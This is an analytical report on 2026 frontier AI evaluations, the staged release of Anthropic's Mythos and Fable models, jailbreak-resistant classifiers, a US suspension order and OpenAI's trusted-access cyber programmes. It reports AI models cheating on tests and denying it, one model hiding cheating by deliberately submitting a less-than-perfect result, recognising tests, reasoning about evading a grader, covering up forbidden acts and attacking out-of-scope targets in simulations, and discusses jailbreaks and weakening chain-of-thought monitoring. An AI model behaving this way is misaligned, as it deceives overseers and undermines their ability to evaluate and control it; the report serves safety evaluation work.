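METR had already disputed Anthropic's risk assessment of a weaker model, Opus 4.6. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" risk rating for that model and earlier ones. METR had seen some of the unpublished material, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

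The results since then have been somewhat reassuring. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 on Anthropic's scale, compared with 161 for Opus 5 and 159 for Mythos 5, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Anthropic now thinks progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old pace. METR found Mythos 5.1 impressive at a task with a clear score, though its training may have included similar tasks. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although it would noticeably speed up researchers.

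Yet Anthropic's confidence fell again in its August risk report, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It has redacted many of its measures of research speed, and it admits that they lag behind events. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement would also lag, because the company could confirm that a faster pace had lasted several months only after those months had passed.

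## What the tests cannot establish

Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers relied mostly on things the model had failed to do, and so did much of the reassurance about biological risks. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a model that fails a test might have succeeded with different tools, different instructions or more time.

Testers still have to check that a success is real, because a high score can come from a shortcut. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers can usually detect a shortcut by reading the record of the attempt or repeating it, and a success that survives this check shows that the model can do the task.

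Checking the record of a failure establishes much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two flaws that stronger models found easiest to exploit. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 recognised those two flaws as the best candidates but could not turn them into exploits. With them gone, it searched more widely and got further with other flaws. Its lower score on the original test was partly due to where it spent its effort.

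### How much effort brings out an ability

To elicit a model's capabilities, testers remove its refusals, give it search engines and specialist software, rewrite their instructions after studying its mistakes, and allow it more time or more attempts. They can also train it further on the task itself, which takes much more work.

The tools alone can make a large difference to a model's test results. On the low-level code task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental tools, which Anthropic equates to more than 40 hours of human work. Its result with standard tools equates to just under eight hours. A team with only the standard tools would have judged the same model far less capable.

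Anthropic puts more effort into some tests than others. In the automated biology tests on Mythos Preview, it tried several snapshots of the model and reported the highest score from any of them. It ran the cyber tests at the default effort setting and without extended thinking mode, although the model had a tool that let it stop and think. On tests of whether the model could complete a hidden task unnoticed, Anthropic thought its results were close to the best that instructions alone could produce. Finding a much greater ability, if there was one, would have taken extra training, which Anthropic had not tried.

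Mistakes in the testing software can also hide a model's abilities. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that a bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, at a time, even if they could handle a million. It reran the affected tests on Opus 4.6 and concluded that its earlier decisions still held. Anthropic also acknowledges in the system card that oversights found late in the evaluation "had put us at risk of underestimating model capabilities", and that it is not confident it has found every problem of this kind.

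A model can seem to gain abilities after release even if the company never changes it. After the company's few weeks of testing, customers have months to build better tools, share instructions that work and pay for more computing time. One group of outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four, even on a simplified version of the problem. They attributed the missed fifth insight to weaknesses in the model's research judgement combined with a shortage of time, so a longer test might have ended differently.

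A company can allow for later discoveries by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. That requires an estimate of how much ability the tests have missed, and Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin in 2024 because it could not work out how large it should be.

### When every model passes

Better elicitation can't rescue a saturated test. A failure on a hard test gives some reassurance, but a saturated test gives none.

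Even very hard tests can saturate quickly. Cyber ranges often contain weaknesses that the designers put there, but Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range AISI had built, simulates a company network with no deliberate way in, and its design had gone through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

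Testers respond by writing harder tests or using real software. Anthropic now prefers real cybersecurity tasks to fixed benchmarks. Real tasks stay difficult for longer, but maintainers fix the flaws a model finds, so the next model can't take the same test unless someone keeps the old version of the software, as Anthropic did with Firefox.

When tests cannot settle a question, companies rely more on the judgement of their staff. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for its conclusion about Mythos Preview and AI research. This is difficult because the model's remaining weaknesses are in work that is hard to mark. It is already very strong at tasks that a computer can mark, which have a clear goal and measure of success.

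Anthropic responded by publishing examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the user found four factual errors in a long technical tutorial the model had written. The user asked it twice to check its facts and still found errors. In another, the model correctly said that Anthropic's developer interface would accept a certain kind of message, then confidently changed its answer. A quick test settled the question, but the model ran it only when the user asked.

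These examples make the judgement easier to believe, since few companies would keep a researcher who worked like that. They don't show how often such mistakes happen, because Anthropic picked them from internal reports of problems. They also don't rule out that the model is greatly speeding up research through a narrower skill, though Anthropic considered this unlikely and expected that staff would notice.

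### Small samples and rare failures

A small number of trials is weak evidence that something never happens. Suppose a safeguard fails on a fixed share *p* of attempts, and testers make 300 independent attempts without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% if *p* is 1% and lower if *p* is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. They can't say it is zero, and a safeguard with a 1% failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million attempts.

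The limit shrinks slowly as testers add attempts. When there are many attempts, it is roughly three divided by the number of clean ones, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,300 | 0.13% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Biologists using Mythos Preview wrote twelve protocols for producing a virus, and none was complete. That result alone is compatible with a success rate of up to 22% among similar biologists. The true rate is probably well below 22%, because the protocols averaged more than four critical mistakes, and most were not close to complete. Still, if one in twenty similar biologists would succeed, a trial this small could easily include none of them.

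The automated behavioural audit of Mythos Preview had about 2,300 sessions, far too few to reliably detect the rarest behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its staff's coding work, it found clear cases of early versions of the model covering up a forbidden act in fewer than one in a million transcripts. At that rate, 2,300 sessions would have at most about a 0.2% chance of containing even one such case.

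The audit is better at finding faults than this calculation suggests, because the investigator model searches for them and tries again when one approach fails. But for the same reason, its results can't show how often a fault would appear in everyday use. Companies need to monitor real work to measure that, so some of the evidence arrives only after people have started using the model.

### Why attackers are not a random sample

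The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. Neither assumption holds for a determined attacker, who learns from each refusal and looks for the weakest point. If 300 ordinary harmful requests all fail, evaluators still know little about whether someone who has studied those failures would succeed.

Attackers can also learn from each other. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, most attempts that copy it will succeed until the company responds. The safeguard's failure rate for those users can jump from almost zero to almost 100% even though the safeguard hasn't changed. An average over all attempts wouldn't show this jump, since most people who send a harmful request are not skilled attackers.

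Even the runs in an ordinary test may be less independent than they look. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on the Firefox test used the same two flaws, so its 250 attempts are very good evidence about those flaws but much weaker evidence about browser flaws in general.

Testers therefore also measure how much skilled work it takes to defeat a safeguard. According to a British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is real progress, but the figure shows only that several hours were enough for AISI's team, and a more skilled attacker might need less time.

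### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour in the test would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, but they may notice this without writing it down. Anthropic looked for such cases by training an early version of Mythos Preview to turn the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In one staged conversation, a user of a fictional illegal marketplace tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its internal activity referred to the exchange as a safety evaluation.

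Anthropic found signs of this kind in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Of individual replies, 7.6% showed clear signs of recognising a test, whether written or not, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3% (seven of roughly 2,700 replies). So the model often seems to distinguish tests from real work, although Anthropic notes that it might also suspect a test more often in real high-stakes situations. The method is new and can add invented details, and its results agreed only weakly with those of a second method.

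Researchers tested whether this recognition affected behaviour by weakening the internal signals linked to it in an early version of the model and running the audit again. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. It was still less common than in unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

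This suggests that the audit makes the model look somewhat better behaved than it is, but not that the model has a completely different character when it thinks nobody is testing it. However, the researchers could weaken the signals only slightly before the model's answers stopped making sense, and they could not weaken signals they had not found. More realistic tests would also help, since few real users try to buy uranium from a chatbot.

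### Deliberate underperformance

Some researchers worry about **sandbagging**, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance to avoid the stricter safeguards a high score would bring. Anthropic checked for it by having Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts from tests of Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities and score them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above a set level, all of which came from AI research tasks.

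Anthropic judged that only one showed real signs of sandbagging. The model had found the correct answers through access it was not supposed to use. It then submitted a very good result instead of a perfect one, because a perfect one would have looked suspicious. Its written reasoning suggests that it was trying to hide the cheating, not its ability. In four other cases, the model found a way to cheat but declined to use it on ethical grounds, even when that meant a score of zero. Refusing to cheat can therefore also make a model look less capable.

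The check is useful but limited, because Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than the model whose work it was reading and would probably miss a convincing mistake unless the model had written down its reason for making it. Extra training is a stronger check. When only correct answers are rewarded, a model that holds back loses the reward, so an ability it was hiding should tend to appear. Anthropic had not done this for the tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards, and it lists the omission as one reason for its limited confidence in those tests.

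A model could also try to escape notice by misbehaving so rarely that tests of normal size would never catch it. Anthropic tested this skill with harmless actions, such as using a particular name in a piece of code. It told Mythos Preview to do this in 1% of attempts, or about 40 times in 4,000. The model never did it without help, and did it 18 times with the prompt that worked best. It seems to lack the skill for now, but this conclusion too rests on the model failing a test, and a single change of prompt raised the count from zero to nearly half the target.

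### Reasoning that testers cannot read

The reviewer knew why Mythos Preview had submitted the less accurate answer because the model had written down its reason. Many models write out their reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before they answer. Testers and automated monitors read it for signs of cheating or deception, but this works only if the relevant reasoning is in the text.

Anthropic admitted that the late oversights had also put it at risk of trusting this kind of monitoring too much. A training incident may have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning. In a few training attempts, the model's internal activity indicated, though its text did not, that it was considering how a grader would mark its work, and in one case how to keep the grader from noticing something.

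One possible explanation is a hidden code, in which the choice of words or punctuation carries information that a reader would miss. To test for this, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original texts of mathematical reasoning and another on paraphrases that should have destroyed any code. The two did about equally well, so they probably learned almost entirely from the ordinary meaning of the words. Even without a hidden code, though, a model can still leave things out of what it writes.

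In March 2026 the evidence on whether models could hide things in their written reasoning was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what that reasoning contained, which made hiding things there harder.

The outlook had worsened by the end of the year. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, though it called its two measures "imperfect proxies". In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),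 stated that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's results, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when testers told them to, but AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Written reasoning is still worth reading because it has exposed real misconduct, but finding nothing suspicious in it is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

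### From a test score to harm

International safety standards define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm to people, and a test score measures neither. Anthropic acknowledges that the link between the uplift it measures and the real danger depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as practical laboratory skill and the difficulty of getting materials.

A simple calculation shows how much the tests leave out. The expected number of successful attacks each year is the number of people who try, multiplied by each person's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people a year try to make a certain weapon and each has a one in 10,000 chance. On average, one would succeed every 200 years, and a model that doubled everyone's chance would make that one every 100 years. If the original chance were one in 1,000, the same doubling would change the average from one success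 every 20 years to one every ten.

An uplift trial estimates how much a model multiplies the chance that someone trying to build a weapon will succeed. It doesn't measure the chance of success without the model or the number of people who try, so it could produce the same result in two worlds where these differ. The model might also persuade more people to try. Laboratory studies should help estimate the chance of success without the model, but they won't show how many people want to build a weapon.

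Tests also cover only the harms that someone thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the research on each stage of managing risk. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions and on the tools people connect to it. Most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

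Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three kinds: those with no scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. The distinction matters because companies could list misuses more carefully now, but nobody has an agreed method for converting a test score into a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions, and they warn that an area with few known problems may be one that researchers don't yet understand well enough to describe what is wrong.

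### What tests establish well

Despite these limits, verified successes in tests can provide firm evidence of what a model can do at minimum. If Astra has broken into a well-protected browser, it is at least that capable. This evidence is enough to justify strengthening safeguards, but not removing them.

Comparisons between models are also fairly reliable when testers give each model the same tasks, tools and time. A test that underestimates one model's ability will often underestimate another's, so the difference between their scores can be informative even if both scores are too low. The comparison is less reliable if only one model recognises the test, or if one has had much more practice with the tools.

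Tests are perhaps most useful for finding specific faults. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI ran it through simulated cyber evaluations to find out whether it would attack targets that were out of bounds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model would attempt but not whether its safeguards would stop it. The result doesn't predict how many real attacks there will be, but OpenAI can use it to identify what to correct and can repeat the test afterwards.

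Anthropic also changed the training of Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents with early versions. It did not see the same severe misbehaviour in the final version, although the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

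## Limited release: from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

A company that can't determine how dangerous a model is can release it to a few users first and learn from what happens. Anthropic's 2026 releases provide the fullest public record of this staged approach. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June, it began selling a model of the same class to the public, but switched that model off three days later in response to a US government order.

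### Defenders first

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Because the model was skilled at breaking into software, Anthropic offered it only to partners doing defensive work. The company's scaling policy had not required this restriction, so it also did not determine when the restriction should end. Anthropic said only that it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

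The programme, Project Glasswing, started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Under the terms, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work.

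Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is the most reliable of these because the browser's own maintainers judged that the flaws needed fixing.

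Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it published what happened to the flaws afterwards.

| High or critical flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, according to those checks | 1,587 |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
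| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include 175 flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive reports immediately.

About nine in ten of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview reported were real. But more than a third of the flaws that people checked were either false alarms or less serious than the model had estimated. Repairs were the bigger problem. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

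The slow repairs weaken the argument that releasing a model in stages lets defenders fix their software before attackers get a similar tool. The industry customarily gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but only nine weeks passed between the launch of Glasswing and the general release of Fable 5. Many of the flaws were probably still unfixed in June. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model. The head start therefore probably helped large companies more than volunteer projects.

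Glasswing was also small compared with the need. On 2 June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also thought that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the best cyber tools. It could not reach that many defenders by choosing partners a few dozen at a time.

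### One model in two versions

Anthropic wrote in that 2 June announcement that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other company had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

The two statements conflict less than they appear to. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of honest users. With Fable 5 it gave up precision for the time being, acknowledging that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it had accepted overly broad ones in biology to release the model sooner. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Still, neither announcement gives a standard that the safeguards failed on 2 June and met a week later.

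Fable 5, the public version of the model, has classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (training a rival model on large numbers of Claude's answers). When a classifier detects one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so the user still gets a useful answer in many cases. When programs connect to Fable 5 directly, flagged requests are blocked and a reason is given, unless the developer has chosen to have Opus answer them.

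Anthropic's system card describes a cyber safeguard with two steps. A probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system then uses the results of both to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long autonomous tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

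In early use, fewer than 5% of sessions switched to Opus 4.8. The rate varied widely between users because most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might seldom reach the model they were paying for. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It no longer thought this was enough, because the model had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might use it for dangerous research that doesn't mention weapons.

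Trusted access was meant to restore the blocked abilities for some of these users. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of life scientists, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. This would limit what a vetted user could do with the model outside their own field.

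Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted the data so it could detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train models on it. The company admitted that the change hurt its dealings with customers.

None of these measures protects against someone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by theft, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

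### How the safeguards held up in tests

Fable 5's classifiers performed well when nobody was trying to get around them. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known browser flaws, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic then offered outside testers rewards for jailbreaks, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal one. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Other outside organisations found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial period of testing.

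AISI's partial result arguably deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours. A skilled team that makes partial progress in a short time might succeed with more, and Anthropic released the model without knowing whether that would happen. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch an attacker before large-scale use. On 30 June it still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

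### The limit on AI research

When Fable 5 launched, its limit on helping to develop frontier AI models worked differently from its other safeguards. Within two days, on 11 June, Anthropic changed it to work like the others, which switch to an Opus model and show a notice in the app. The notice is important because a researcher who doesn't know about a limit could mistake a restricted answer for the model's best attempt.

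Anthropic's stated reason for any limit was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers, who might then build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The classifier covers work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models, and Anthropic expects it not to affect the vast majority of AI research. But it also hinders Anthropic's competitors, and one heading in the system card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". An outsider can't easily separate the safety motive from the commercial one, because both lead to the same restriction.

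### The suspension

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

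The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability specific to Mythos-class models.

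A safeguard can fail without much danger if it blocks more than just dangerous requests. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block many requests that look slightly suspicious but are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, or a few of the ambiguous ones, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June minor.

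The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what a more ambitious attacker could have obtained with the same method, and the government could reasonably have worried about that.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic described the behaviour it was now blocking as ordinary defensive work, so the fix disrupted legitimate programmers' work to prevent something the company didn't consider dangerous.

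### The government's reasons

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

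Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

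According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with the order, though both could be reasonable, since safeguards that stop nearly all criminals might not stop a foreign intelligence service. But Kessler's testimony, as S&P Global reported it, does not cover what CAISI had found before 12 June.

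The order also went much further than its stated reason, covering nearly every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A more basic legal question is whether answering a prompt from abroad counts as exporting a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user never receives the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work). The government could reply that foreign laboratories can distil a model through its answers. The essay responds that export rules make a similar exception for finished software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

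The bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control in earlier opinions, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the bureau's authority to such use. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. This suggests the government cared at least as much about who used the model as about what the classifiers blocked. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented". Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

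Anthropic had argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That seems right, since its own experts and others expect every model to have such jailbreaks. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. By the end of the month, it had also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models.

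### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because the industry had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one that scores each jailbreak on four criteria, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
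| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, while the others describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. In the most severe cases, Anthropic would begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. An example would be an attacker already using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to a power grid. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

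By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. It might score higher on ease of use, and the proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model. The discoverability score could also mislead, because a jailbreak known to only one intelligence service would score low, yet the Commerce Department's letter was about that sort of user.

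Unlike the companies' capability thresholds, the scale also has a moving baseline, because it compares a jailbroken model with whatever is available now, including rival models. The same jailbreak would get a lower score each time a competitor released a stronger model, even if the harm it made possible stayed the same. The scale is therefore sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor way to judge whether AI models as a whole have become too dangerous.

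### Access to later versions

Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions since Fable 5. It limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page about the next restricted model.

mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on a personal website, lists three ways for organisations to get access to Mythos 5.1: Project Glasswing, a verification programme for cyber defenders, and a programme for life scientists that Anthropic runs with the US government. It says that only American organisations could get access as of September. If so, access to the newest model was geographically narrower than Glasswing had been on 2 June, when Anthropic was adding partners in more than 15 countries. Defenders elsewhere would have had to rely on older models or on Fable, which hands most of their requests to a weaker model.

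### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started with a different approach. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after identity checks, and to monitor for misuse. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor.

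OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, including independent researchers. It also creates many more accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain under a false identity. Anthropic could watch 50 large partners more easily, but its early choices left out most of the people who maintain smaller systems.

By August OpenAI had divided trusted users into two groups: Daybreak Blue, for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and Daybreak Red, for simulating attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. The version for Blue users answered 2%, and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%.

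Joining Daybreak Blue therefore changed almost nothing for this kind of work. The test covered requests close to real attacks, not the routine defensive work that Blue is for, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* also describes GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilling a request that the previous Red model had refused, so OpenAI was loosening the limits for Red users as its models improved.

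On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security specialists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only High. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that it does better than Astra on most cyber tasks. Mythos 5, by contrast, has the same abilities as Fable 5, with fewer of them blocked. OpenAI gives its Cyber models extra training to improve their security skills, some of which attackers could also use. Someone who stole a trusted user's account would therefore get a model more capable of attacks than the public model would be even without its safeguards.

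OpenAI's results show why defenders would want GPT-6 Cyber anyway. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, 588 of which nobody had reported before. Each exploit could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws with the same research software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and OpenAI says Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. As Bot Mutiny points out, these are OpenAI's own figures, but maintainers can confirm individual flaws when they repair them. Reports on this scale will also add to the repair backlog that Anthropic described in May.

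OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Vetting users can't keep a model within scope, because a model that attacks out-of-bounds targets, as Astra did in AISI's simulations, could do the same for a well-meaning user with a valid account.

Shao reports that Google now has a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. All three companies now give selected outsiders abilities that they block for the public, and they choose those outsiders in more similar ways than before. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to roughly 200 and added ways to apply. In April, OpenAI wanted its cyber tools to be as widely available as possible, but it gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of Red customers and planned to include the rest over the following weeks.

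## Withholding a model and using it only inside the company

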